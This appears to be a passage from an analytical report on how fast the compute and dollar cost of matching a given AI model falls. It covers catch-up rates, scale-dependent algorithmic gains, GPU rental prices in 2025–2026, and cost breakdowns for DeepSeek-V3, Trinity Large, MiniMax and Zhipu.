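The forecast could still be resolved in two ways. Someone could run the old index's ten tests on the recent models trained with the least compute, or the two forecasters could agree on a different yardstick. One candidate is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is designed to keep scores comparable as new tests are added. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* page lists the model's score as 144, so the question would become how little training compute anyone had used by September 29, 2026 to reach 144. This differs slightly from the original bet and still requires a good estimate of the winning model's training compute. But it would provide a data point on catch-up from an efficient starting model, which the existing estimates lack.

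### Compute needed after one, two and three years

Anson Ho's figures of 2×, 10× and 50× are reasonable values to calculate with. The 2× figure fits the long comparisons with GPT-2 and GPT-3. The 10× figure is close to the two results from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that best match the idea of catch-up, and not far below Scher's median. The 50× figure is near Scher's weighted mean but has the weakest support, because most of the known errors (wasteful first models, underestimated compute, training for the tests) make catch-up look faster than it is. However, closed models with no public compute figure might be more efficient than any in the data, in which case catch-up could be faster than it looks.

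Suppose a developer has just released a comparable model that took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, about as much as DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. After t years, another developer needs 4 × 10²⁴ / aᵗ FLOP to match it, where a is the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

| Years since release | At 2× a year | At 10× a year | At 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 2 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ | 8 × 10²² |
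| 2 | 1 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²² | 1.6 × 10²¹ |
| 3 | 5 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²¹ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ |

The first year's row can also be used to interpret a resolved forecast. Catch-up was slow if the least compute needed to train a model at DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's level in September 2026 was 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and extremely fast if it was 8 × 10²² FLOP.

For a coverage estimate it is often more useful to turn the formula around and ask how long a particular developer has to wait. If the first model took F₀ and the developer can afford F, the wait is

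t = log(F₀ / F) / log a.

If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 2× a year, a developer with a tenth of the original compute waits 3.3 years to reach that capability. The wait is one year at 10× and about seven months at 50×. A developer with a hundredth of the original compute waits twice as long in each case. For a given gap in resources, the wait at the slowest rate is therefore between five and six times the wait at the fastest, a much smaller difference than the table of compute suggests.

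The lower right corner of that table should not be taken literally, because it implies that in three years a general model at this level would take a third of the compute that went into AlphaFold, a far narrower program. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues warned against such extrapolation even at their much slower rate. They calculated that nine years of better methods were equivalent to 22,000 times more compute, but they never observed a gain that large directly in their data and found no compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. A rate of 50× may well hold for a year, while followers copy a new technique or distill a new model, and then drop once they have used up those savings. The average over two or three years is likely to be closer to the middle of the range, so the 50× column is more useful for the first year than for the third.

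## Checking whether newcomers get the same savings

The waiting times above assume that a small developer's compute needs fall as fast as those of the companies in the data, many of which are large. But better methods may save less compute in a small training run than in a large one, and a small developer may not know about them or may use them badly.

Developers differ in skill. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) separates the effects of compute, release date and developer across 809 models released between 2022 and 2025. At the frontier, compute explains 80–90% of the differences in performance. But among smaller models, some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others for the same result. If the compute needed falls 10× a year, a 61-fold gap equals about 1.8 years of progress.

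The formula for the wait can include such differences. If a newcomer needs e times as much compute as an efficient developer would, it waits

t = log(e × F₀ / F) / log a,

with F₀, F and a as before. At a catch-up rate of 10×, a newcomer with a tenth of the original compute waits about a year and a half if e is 3, instead of a year. The coverage period ends with the first unsafeguarded release, so e should describe the best of the likely outside developers rather than a typical one. A value near 61 would make the wait far too long.

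### Savings that grow with the size of the run

A method is scale-dependent if the factor by which it reduces compute changes with the size of the run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by a team mostly from MIT, writes this factor as a function, f. If the old method needs C FLOP to reach some level of performance, the new one needs C / f(C). For a scale-independent method, f is constant, so it might halve the compute of every run. For the scale-dependent methods in the study, f rises with C over most of the range, so large developers save more.

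The team compared two language model designs. An LSTM, the older design, reads text one word at a time and keeps a running memory of it. A Transformer processes all the words in a passage together. Google researchers introduced it in 2017, and nearly every language model now uses it. The training runs used between about 10¹³ and 10¹⁸ FLOP, which is tiny by current standards. Both designs improved with more compute, but the Transformer improved faster. It was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. (A revised version of the paper raises the first figure to 7.9.) Between those two points, each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the Transformer's advantage by about 2.6.

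The team then extended the curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, its figure for the compute frontier in 2025, and got a total gain of 21,400× over the LSTM. The switch to the Transformer accounts for 846×. Another factor of nearly 10 comes from the "Chinchilla" rule of 2022, which corrected developers' practice of making models too large for the amount of training text. These two innovations make up 91% of the gain, measured in logarithms because savings multiply. The other changes the team tested saved little, and about the same proportion at every size. Undoing four later improvements to the Transformer together raised the compute needed by a factor of only 1.3, although separate tests had suggested 3.4.

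Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* applies the same results to a developer whose compute never grows. At a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, the gain from 2017 to 2025 is 155× instead of 21,400×, so efficiency improves about 1.9× a year instead of 3.3×. Almost all of the 155× comes from the switch to the Transformer, and a newcomer in 2026 can't make that saving again.

Scale-dependent methods help even less when a developer is trying to catch up to a fixed capability. The training run needed to reach that capability gets smaller each year, so each new method of this kind saves less, while leading developers benefit more because they train larger models each year.

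Suppose that every year somebody finds a new method that would cut the compute for a 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP training run tenfold, but whose advantage shrinks in smaller runs as quickly as the Transformer's did. The first method reduces the compute to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. At that size, the second cuts compute by a factor of only 10 / 2.6, or 3.8, to about 10²³ FLOP. The third then cuts it by a factor of only 2.2.

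| Years since release | Compute needed if every method saves 10× at any size | Compute needed if savings shrink like the Transformer's |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²⁴ |
| 1 | 4 × 10²³ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 2 | 4 × 10²² | 1 × 10²³ |
| 3 | 4 × 10²¹ | 5 × 10²² |

How much this matters depends on the developer's compute budget. A developer with a budget of 10²³ FLOP waits about two years instead of 1.6, and one with 5 × 10²² waits three years instead of 1.9. One with only 4 × 10²¹ can never train a comparable model, because the savings disappear once the required compute has fallen about 250-fold. The outside developer who ends the coverage period probably has a fairly large budget, so such a slowdown could leave the period almost unchanged while greatly delaying a lone misuser who wants to train a model from scratch.

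### Reasons to doubt a large slowdown

The right-hand column is an extreme case, since it makes every new method as scale-dependent as the Transformer. The evidence for the Transformer's scale-dependence is also weak at this size. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* objects that the study extrapolates over five orders of magnitude, from 10¹⁸ to 10²³ FLOP, and that the strength of scale-dependence might change with scale. The LSTM runs stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, and a model that takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train is beyond even the extrapolated range. The MIT team also admits that researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better settings for the LSTM might narrow the gap.

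A smaller study found a similar pattern. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) call a method compute-independent if it helps about equally at any size, and compute-dependent if most of its benefit appears in large runs. They tested both kinds on scaled-down versions of GPT-2. Three compute-independent methods together cut the compute needed by a factor of 3.5. The compute-dependent methods made the smaller models worse and matched the baseline only as the models grew. But the main model had 165 million parameters, and the team classified methods partly from published work rather than from tests at several sizes.

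Josephson (2025), a co-author of the same study, attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gains to compute-dependent methods in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* He adds that nearly all the compute-dependent methods the team could find were the Transformer and its derivatives. The case for large compute-dependent gains therefore rests mainly on one invention. Because the Transformer is older than every model in the recent catch-up data, the switch from LSTMs can't explain why the compute needed for a fixed score fell so fast between 2023 and 2025.

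Some of it may still have depended on scale. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each word, are one candidate. In the MIT study they give a constant saving of 2×, but Forethought cites two other estimates, 7× at 10²² FLOP and 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the saving grows with compute. Better data is another candidate, but its savings may shrink with scale. Forethought also cites a paper in which filtering the training text helped less as compute increased, until it was best not to filter at all. A small developer would then gain more from good filtering than a large one.

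Given this mixture, it seems reasonable to use the full catch-up rate until the compute needed has fallen by a factor of about ten, and a lower rate after that. The measured rates are for a fixed score, so they already include any scale-dependence at the sizes people trained, but they don't show what happens in much smaller runs.

### What a small developer can learn from others

Newcomers can use a method that works in small runs only if they know about it, and many of the important methods are public. Researchers publish papers and code, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its architecture. A coalition that publishes weights therefore teaches outside developers something about how to build the next model, whether or not it wants to.

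*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an experiment published on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, gives an idea of how far public knowledge alone can take a small developer. The experiment took one public training recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on the combinations, with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP each. At the largest size, the 2025 text cut the compute needed 12.0-fold compared with the 2019 text, and the 2025 recipe cut it 3.7-fold compared with the 2019 recipe. Using the newest of both cut it 15-fold over the six years, or about 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold total from multiplying the two separate savings.

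At 1.57× a year, a developer with a tenth of the original compute would wait five years, not one. That is probably an overestimate. The experiments covered neither synthetic data nor post-training, and the models were scored on ten fairly easy tests. The paper also points out that many recipe changes are meant to keep very large runs stable, so their value hardly appears at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The result is still a useful warning because it reflects the actual position of a developer with a small budget who uses what is freely available.

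Unpublished knowledge spreads too. Economists call it a knowledge spillover when one firm benefits from another's research without paying for it. Researchers who move from OpenAI to a smaller company such as Mistral take what they know with them. Sometimes knowing that something can be done is enough for others to do it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of RoseTTAFold, a program that a small academic team built within seven months of AlphaFold 2's release. The team knew the outline of AlphaFold 2's design but not its exact architecture or training methods. RoseTTAFold scored 80.3% on a standard measure of accuracy, against 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and by Epoch AI's rough estimate took about half the compute. Similarly, several other developers had reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1, and some used several times less training compute.

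### Matching the leaders versus reaching a fixed level

Epoch AI discusses these examples to assess whether companies with a tenth of the leaders' compute can compete at the frontier. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined.

A company with a tenth of the leaders' compute can try to invent better methods than theirs, copy their methods, or use their models. Epoch AI asks whether each approach helps the poorer company more than the leaders, since a method that helps both equally leaves the gap unchanged. Invention probably favors the leaders, who can afford more experiments and pay better. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. The leaders can copy too, and copying takes time. A company that understood a new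 method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it. Training on a stronger model's outputs does favor the poorer company, and Epoch AI's weak guess is that it narrows the gap severalfold without closing it. Epoch AI concludes that the poorer company probably can't make up the difference, though a breakthrough on the scale of reasoning models could change that.

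This conclusion is about how developers rank against each other, whereas the coverage period depends on a fixed level of capability. If better methods help everyone equally, a company with a tenth of the leader's compute stays just as far behind, but with efficiency gains of 10× a year it can match the leader's current model in a year. Epoch AI's own chart fits this, since it shows open-weight models trailing the frontier by a roughly constant time, which means they still reach each level, but later.

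In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models trained on small budgets will converge in performance with the best ones. All three also worked on the study of LSTMs and Transformers, although the two papers point to different conclusions.

Their argument starts from the way prediction error falls with compute:

L = A × C^(−α) + L₀.

L₀ is the error that would remain however much compute a developer used, because text is partly unpredictable. With their value of α = 0.155, each tenfold increase in compute removes about 30% of the error above L₀, so each further tenfold increase reduces the leader's error by less than the one before.

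Now let a "meek" developer spend $1,000 on training every year, which bought about 10²⁰ FLOP at the start (C₀). Better methods multiply its effective compute by g_alg = 2.8 a year and better chips by g_h = 1.4. The leader starts from the same place and gets the same improvements, but also increases its spending by g_i = 3.57 a year. After t years the gap between them is

A × [(g_alg × g_h)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α) − A × [(g_alg × g_h × g_i)ᵗ × C₀]^(−α).

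Both terms shrink toward zero, so the gap has to close eventually. With these values it grows to about 0.20 after 3.3 years, then falls to 0.09 after ten years and 0.01 after twenty. By the tenth year the leader spends more than 300,000 times as much as the meek developer. The timing is sensitive to α. With an older published value of 0.057, the gap doesn't peak until about year ten.

The argument assumes that both developers are learning to predict the same fixed body of text, which gives them the same floor, L₀. Gundlach and colleagues say they are unsure whether this holds for models that learn by trial and error or from data they generate themselves, and much recent progress has come from such training. A small gap in error can also mean a large gap in ability. The same researchers treat the chance of completing a p-step task as the chance of completing one step, raised to the power p.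 For a 32-step attack, like the one on the British institute's simulated network, a model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish 52% of its attempts, and one that gets each step right 95% of the time would finish only 19%.

Their own data are also mixed. Models that are cheap to run have quickly caught up with the best ones. For training, they had only parameter counts, which suggested that the gap was constant or even growing, and they call the evidence inconclusive.

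The model also applies the same improvement in methods to every developer, an assumption that scale-dependence puts in doubt. If the meek developer's methods improve only 1.9× a year, as in Forethought's calculation for constant compute, the gap after ten years is 0.17 instead of 0.09, and convergence still happens but later.

A coverage estimate can do without convergence, as long as the small developer's own error keeps falling.

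### If leading laboratories stop publishing

Secrecy might slow newcomers with tiny budgets, but probably not well-funded ones, who can run larger tests and are likelier to end the coverage period. Forethought argues that scale-dependent methods become hard to miss as compute grows. If nobody had discovered the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one might have a 100-fold advantage over an LSTM instead of a 1,000-fold one, and anybody who tried it in a large run would notice. The advantage is much less obvious in a small run. It was about sixfold at 10¹⁵ FLOP, and the compute-dependent methods that Sanderson and colleagues tried on their smaller models looked like mistakes.

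Data is probably easier to keep secret than architecture, because the weights of a released model don't show what text it was trained on. If better data is the main source of savings, that secrecy is a real obstacle for newcomers. Most of the public collections in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* are selections from the same archive of web pages, and the paper notes that people can only improve a fixed stock so far. Meanwhile, leading companies spend billions of dollars on data, according to Epoch AI.

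The largest American companies already published little about their best models in 2023–2025, when researchers measured the fast catch-up rates, so newcomers would slow down less than it seems if these companies published even less. It would matter more if developers like DeepSeek, which publish their methods along with their weights, also stopped. Even if that cut the catch-up rate from 10× to 5× a year, a developer with a tenth of the original compute would wait 1.4 years instead of one to match the original model.

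## Converting compute into the full cost of a model

The waiting times so far depend on how much compute a developer can afford. Organizations set budgets in dollars, so the next step is to price the compute, then everything else that goes into a model.

### From FLOP to dollars

Developers outside the largest companies mostly rent their chips by the hour. The cost of a training run is then

dollars = FLOP / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price.

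Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if it never had to wait for data. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches in practice, and the factor of 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

At 40% utilization, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips that became the standard for AI training in 2023. An H100 peaks at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training, so at that utilization it does about 1.42 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour. The run costs $1.2 million at $1.70 per chip-hour and $1.65 million at $2.35. A cluster of 2,048 chips would finish it in two weeks, and a cluster of 128 in about seven and a half months.

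Using the wrong peak speed is an easy mistake. Nvidia also advertises a figure twice as high, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zeros that the chip can skip, and 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak again. An estimate that uses a higher peak but still assumes 40% utilization will come out at half the true cost or less. Utilization is harder to guess than peak speed because it depends on the model's design and the team's skill.

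### What an hour costs in late 2026

The two hourly prices come from *The Great GPU Shortage*, a 2026 article by SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. Each month, SemiAnalysis surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers about one-year rental contracts and checks their answers against actual deals. The price it reports for an H100 fell to a low of $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and reached $2.35 by March 2026, a rise of almost 40%.

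Most people in the market had expected the H100 to get cheaper, because Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips do more work per dollar. But demand for running models, especially for agents that work through long tasks, grew faster than supply. The price of computer memory had also risen four- or fivefold in a year. Server makers raised their prices by more than that increase justified, and some rental companies responded by delaying or abandoning new clusters. By March, SemiAnalysis found that customers had booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September.

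The firm's longer price history, published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, shows that a one-year H100 contract cost $2.70 to $3.40 an hour in the first half of 2023. The price then fell gradually for two and a half years before rising. In April 2026, the last month in the public series, the range was $2.10 to $2.70.

Several other measures cover the months since then, but they don't agree. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026), an article on a Korean news site, reports that the price on Ornn, a platform for trading computing power, was $3.28 on September 7, up 22% in a month. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of completed rentals at $2.74 in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes names neither index, so its figures deserve less weight. In November,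 Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found median posted prices of $3.92 on demand and $3.26 for customers who reserve chips in advance. Those medians leave out negotiated contracts, which are usually cheaper.

| Date | Type of price | H100, per hour | 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | One-year contract, middle of range | $3.05 | $2.1 million |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 | $1.2 million |
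| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 | $1.65 million |
| September 2026 | Ornn | $3.28 | $2.3 million |
| October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 | $1.9 million |
| November 2026 | Posted, reserved | $3.26 | $2.3 million |
| November 2026 | Posted, on demand | $3.92 | $2.75 million |

About $2.75 seems a reasonable working price for a developer that signs a contract in late 2026, with a plausible range of $2.35 to $3.30. At $2.75, a dollar buys about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which matches the illustrative price in the opening section.

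Compute prices may already be changing direction again. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*, from late November, describes a sudden surplus of Nvidia servers. But Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, expects computing to become more expensive to provide because borrowing costs are rising and opposition to new data centers is growing.

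A low hourly price can also be misleading, because it comes with a commitment. A developer that signed a one-year contract for 2,048 H100s at $2.35 would owe about $42 million, although the 10²⁴ FLOP run needs the cluster for only two weeks. It could use the remaining time for experiments or sublet the chips, as some renters do. It could instead rent 128 chips for the year for $2.6 million and accept a slow run. SemiAnalysis assumes a 25% prepayment for contracts of three months or longer, which adds to the difficulty for a small organization. Early in 2026, even a small cluster was hard to find. When SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100s or H200s, half the providers it asked had none left.

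### Newer chips

Rental prices for one old chip don't capture the gains from moving to a new one. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, finds that chip price-performance has grown by 49% a year since 2023, after adjusting for inflation. Price-performance was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Blackwell chips came to make up most new spending.

Epoch AI's figure describes the purchase price of chips, so a developer that rents benefits only if the rental company passes the savings on. Sarı's November prices allow a rough check. The B300, a Blackwell chip, peaks at about 2.25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second in 16-bit arithmetic, 2.3 times the H100's peak. Its median reserved price was $5.02 an hour, or $2.21 per H100-equivalent, a third less than the H100's $3.26. On demand, however, the B300 cost $9.32, or $4.10 per H100-equivalent, slightly more than an H100. Only customers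 who could commit in advance benefited, and they got most of the improvement.

This comparison assumes the same utilization on both chips, and Sarı warns that the reserved prices mix contracts of different lengths from different providers. Only 10% of the B300 listings showed confirmed availability, compared with 30% for the H100.

### When rents rise while methods improve

From October 2025 to March 2026, the price of renting compute rose while the compute needed for a fixed capability kept falling, so those five months are a useful test of which affects cost more. Suppose reaching a capability in October took 10²⁴ FLOP, so the final training run cost $1.2 million.

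| Catch-up rate | Compute needed in March 2026 | Cost in March 2026 | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 7.5 × 10²³ FLOP | $1.24 million | up 4% |
| 10× a year | 3.8 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.63 million | down 47% |
| 50× a year | 2.0 × 10²³ FLOP | $0.32 million | down 73% |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls 10× a year, the cost of training nearly halves despite the rise in chip rental prices, but if it falls only 2× a year, the cost rises slightly. The break-even rate is about 2.2× a year. Nearly every recent estimate is higher than that, so even a severe chip shortage probably only slowed the fall in training costs.

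Over longer periods, the price of compute matters much more if catch-up is slow. The next table shows how long the cost of a final run takes to fall tenfold, first if developers get the full 49% yearly gain and then if the price of compute doesn't change.

| Catch-up rate | Compute gets 49% cheaper per year in performance terms | Price of compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|
| 2× a year | 2.1 years | 3.3 years |
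| 10× a year | 10 months | 12 months |
| 50× a year | 6 months | 7 months |

With a catch-up rate of 10×, an estimator who gets the chip trend completely wrong is off by only two months. Narrowing the range of catch-up rates is therefore more useful than forecasting rents. The exception is a short-term forecast for a developer with very little money, for whom a 40% rise in rents could determine whether a training run happens this year.

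### DeepSeek-V3 and its $5.6 million

The best-known cost estimate for training an open-weight model is for DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported that training took 2.788 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. At an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU hour, the total is $5.576 million. DeepSeek used its own cluster, so this is an estimate of what renting the GPUs would have cost, not the amount it spent.

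DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours are a good test of the conversion formula. The model uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was pre-trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The usual rule of 6 × parameters × tokens gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, so at 40% utilization the formula gives 2.3 million chip-hours. DeepSeek reported 2.66 million for pre-training, only 15% more, which implies a utilization of about 35%.

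The $5.6 million figure is believable as the price of a final training run. The report states plainly that it excludes earlier research and experiments on the architecture, algorithms and data, but many people took it for the cost of creating the model. The figure also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting and cleaning the text.

A less obvious omission from V3's total is the work of training another DeepSeek model, from the R1 series, whose outputs V3 learned to reason from. Post-training took only 5,000 of the 2.788 million GPU hours, or $10,000, partly because V3 could learn from those outputs. A newcomer can now download a teacher model for free, so it might pay as little for post-training as DeepSeek's accounts suggest, though it would still have to pay for its own failed experiments.

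### Trinity Large and its $20 million

Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, is closer to the kind of outside developer that a coverage estimate has to consider. Until 2025 it mostly fine-tuned other developers' models. In January 2026 it released Trinity Large, an open-weight model with 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active for each token. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Arcee trained the model on 17 trillion tokens with a cluster of 2,048 B300 GPUs. VentureBeat reported that the run took 33 days.

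By the same rule as before, the run took 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 40% utilization, B300s would need 410,000 chip-hours. But 2,048 chips running for 33 days is 1.62 million chip-hours, four times as many, which implies a utilization of only about 10%.

The model's design probably explains part of this. Trinity Large is sparse: only 4 of the 256 "experts" in each layer process a given token, plus one that is always on. This keeps arithmetic low, but the chips still have to store all 400 billion parameters and pass data between experts, and they do little calculation while they wait for that data.

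The hardware was also new. Sirovatka and colleagues report that they had intermittent chip faults and tried successive versions of their training software to find one that ran well on B300s. Arcee also decided against 8-bit arithmetic, which can be faster. Its technical chief, Lucas Atkins, told Interconnects, a newsletter on open models, that the run already contained so many untested ideas that the team left some out.

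Trinity Large shows how the formula can underestimate a newcomer's costs. An estimate based only on its FLOP count, assuming H100s at 40% utilization and $1.70 an hour, would have put the run at $1.6 million. Arcee's rent isn't public, but the run would cost $6.5 million at an assumed $4 an hour for a B300, or $8.1 million at the November 2026 reserved price of $5.02.

Neither sum is close to the $20 million that Arcee says it spent. VentureBeat describes that figure as the price of the single 33-day run, but Arcee says in its own announcement, quoted by Interconnects, that the money covered "compute, salaries, data, storage, ops" for four models over six months. Arcee doesn't name the four in that passage, but they are presumably the three Trinity models and AFM-4.5B, a small model it released at the start of the period. Arcee's version is more credible, because even at November's on-demand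 price of $9.32 the run would have cost only $15 million, and booking a whole cluster for a month should cost less than that.

This is a rough reconstruction of where the money went. Atkins says the two smaller Trinity models, Nano and Mini, took about 30 and 45 days on 512 H200s, or some 920,000 chip-hours in total. The hourly prices and the salary in this breakdown are assumptions.

| Item | Basis | Approximate cost |
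|---|---|---|
| Final run of Trinity Large | 1.62 million B300-hours at $4 | $6.5 million |
| Nano and Mini | 920,000 H200-hours at $2.50 | $2.3 million |
| Staff | 30 people for six months at $300,000 a year | $4.5 million |
| Everything else | Remainder | $6.7 million |
| Total | Arcee's figure | $20 million |

The final run comes to about a third of the total. Nano and Mini were partly products, but Arcee chose Mini's size to find problems before the large run, so its cost was in effect spent on an experiment. The remainder has to cover data, storage, post-training and false starts. For example, Sirovatka and colleagues mention that early runs of Trinity Large were unstable, which led them to invent a new way of spreading work among the experts.

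The company DatologyAI prepared the training text for Trinity Large, including more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic data, most of which a language model produced by rewriting web pages. DatologyAI describes data quality and curation at scale as the limiting factor for Arcee once it began to train models from scratch. A model needs about 2 FLOP per parameter to write a token, so if the rewriting model had 8 billion parameters, the rewriting took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the compute used in the final run. The FLOP count for Trinity Large excludes all of this work. DatologyAI may also have given Arcee a good price because a successful model advertises DatologyAI's services, so a less attractive customer might have to pay more.

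The $20 million probably doesn't include all the reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training that teaches a model to reason and use tools. Arcee called the January release a preview because it planned at least another month of this work, and the reasoning version followed in the spring. If Arcee had kept the whole cluster for that month, it would have paid another $5.9 million at $4 per chip per hour, but it may well have used far fewer chips.

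MiniMax reported in June 2025 that the reinforcement learning stage for its M1 model took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in rent, which suggests that this stage can be cheap. However, the figure again covers only the final run, not the attempts that came before it, and developers have since put more compute into reinforcement learning.

### What established developers spend on research

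Arcee was trying to produce one large model quickly. Companies that develop models continuously spend much more on research relative to each final training run. MiniMax and Zhipu had to disclose their spending before they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they are among the few open-weight developers with published accounts.

According to its prospectus, Zhipu spent about 1.6 billion yuan (some $220 million) on research and development in the first half of 2025, most of it on computing. In July it released GLM-4.5, an open-weight model with 32 billion active parameters, trained on 23 trillion tokens. Training a model of that size on that much data requires about 4.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. On H100s at 40% utilization and $2 per GPU-hour, the run would cost $6.2 million, less than 3% of Zhipu's R&D spending in those six months. At Arcee's lower utilization, it would cost about $25 million,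 or 11%.

MiniMax reported spending $189 million on research and development in 2024 and $180 million in the first nine months of 2025. The $534,700 for M1's reinforcement learning is 0.3% of the 2025 figure.

These ratios overstate what it takes to develop one comparable model. MiniMax also develops video and speech models, Zhipu released several other models during the period, and some of the money went into products that came out later. Both companies were also trying to keep up with the best models as they improved, which requires original research. An outside developer that wants to match an older model can copy a published design, avoid most of the failed experiments and stop once the model is good enough.

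For such a developer, Arcee's ratio is the better guide. Arcee's full cost was about three times the actual rent of the final run, but 12 times the $1.6 million that the standard formula gives. A multiplier of three is appropriate when the number of chip-hours is known, and one near ten when an estimator has only a FLOP count and assumes a well-run cluster. Both multipliers are based mainly on one company's successful project. A team that fails once and starts again will pay more, and one that reuses an existing data set and skips the smaller models might pay less.

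### Parts of the bill that don't fall tenfold

A constant multiplier would make the full cost fall as fast as the cost of the final run, which is unlikely. Experiments do get cheaper along with the run, because a team that needs a smaller final model can test its ideas on smaller ones. Salaries and the licensing or collection of data don't fall with the price of compute. The full cost after t years is better written as

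full cost = R × (1 + k) / (a × h)ᵗ + S,

where R is today's cost of the final run, k is the compute spent on experiments, synthetic data and post-training as a multiple of that run, and S is the cost of people and other things that don't depend on compute. As before, a is the catch-up rate and h the yearly gain in computing power per dollar.

At 40% utilization and $2.75 per GPU-hour, the final run of the comparable model, which takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, costs $7.7 million. Arcee's accounts suggest a k of around 1 and an S of perhaps $8 million, though the split between them is a guess. The table keeps the price of compute flat (h = 1).

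| Years since release | Final run alone, at 10× a year | Full cost at 2× a year | Full cost at 10× a year | Full cost at 50× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $7.7 million | $23.4 million | $23.4 million | $23.4 million |
| 1 | $0.8 million | $15.7 million | $9.5 million | $8.3 million |
| 2 | $0.1 million | $11.8 million | $8.2 million | $8.0 million |
| 3 | under $0.01 million | $9.9 million | $8.0 million | $8.0 million |

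At a catch-up rate of 10× a year, the final run gets ten times cheaper in the first year, but the whole project gets only about two and a half times cheaper. After that, nearly all the money goes on people and data, so further savings in compute barely lower the total. The catch-up rate also affects the full cost less than it affects the cost of compute alone. After three years, the full costs at 2× and 50× differ by only a quarter.

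The floor of $8 million is surely too high for later years, because S isn't fixed. A smaller run needs fewer engineers for less time, and nanochat, the $73 recreation of GPT-2, was largely the work of one person. AI systems already do much of the programming such a team once did by hand, and public data sets and training code save more work. So the full cost probably keeps falling after the first year, but the rate depends on how quickly small teams become more productive rather than on the catch-up rate. There is no good measurement of that productivity growth for model training. The table's last rows are best read as a cautious upper limit on the cost, and the column for the final run alone as a lower limit.

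### The price of using a model

People who say that AI is getting cheaper often cite the price of using a model, not the cost of training one. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that what a customer pays to have a model reach a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. This is close to the combined rate for training if the catch-up rate is 10× and chips improve by 49% a year (14.9×), so someone could use it in a training estimate by mistake and not notice.

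Phillips reports that the price of AI output fell during 2026 while the cost of renting chips rose. He attributes the lower prices to competition from open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. A price war reduces what customers pay but doesn't make it cheaper to train a rival model.

In the earlier study *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They found that the price of a given benchmark result fell 5- to 10-fold a year. After they restricted the data to open models, to limit the effect of competition, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, a decline of about 3-fold a year remained, which they attributed to better algorithms. The 3-fold figure describes the efficiency of running models rather than training them.

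A developer can also make a model cheaper to use by spending more on training. If a developer halves the number of active parameters and makes up for the smaller size by training on four times as much text, each answer costs half as much but the training run costs twice as much. Many small models are made this way. A lower price per answer therefore doesn't show that the capability has become easier to build, since the next developer to follow this recipe would need a larger budget.

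A model's usage price is a poor guide to what it cost to make. In the spring of 2026, Trinity Large's output cost $0.90 per million tokens, against $25 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, according to VentureBeat. The 28-fold gap reflects Trinity's sparse design, the two companies' profit margins and their different customers, as well as any difference in what the models cost to make. The sparse design made Trinity cheap to run, but it is probably also one reason its training used the chips so poorly.

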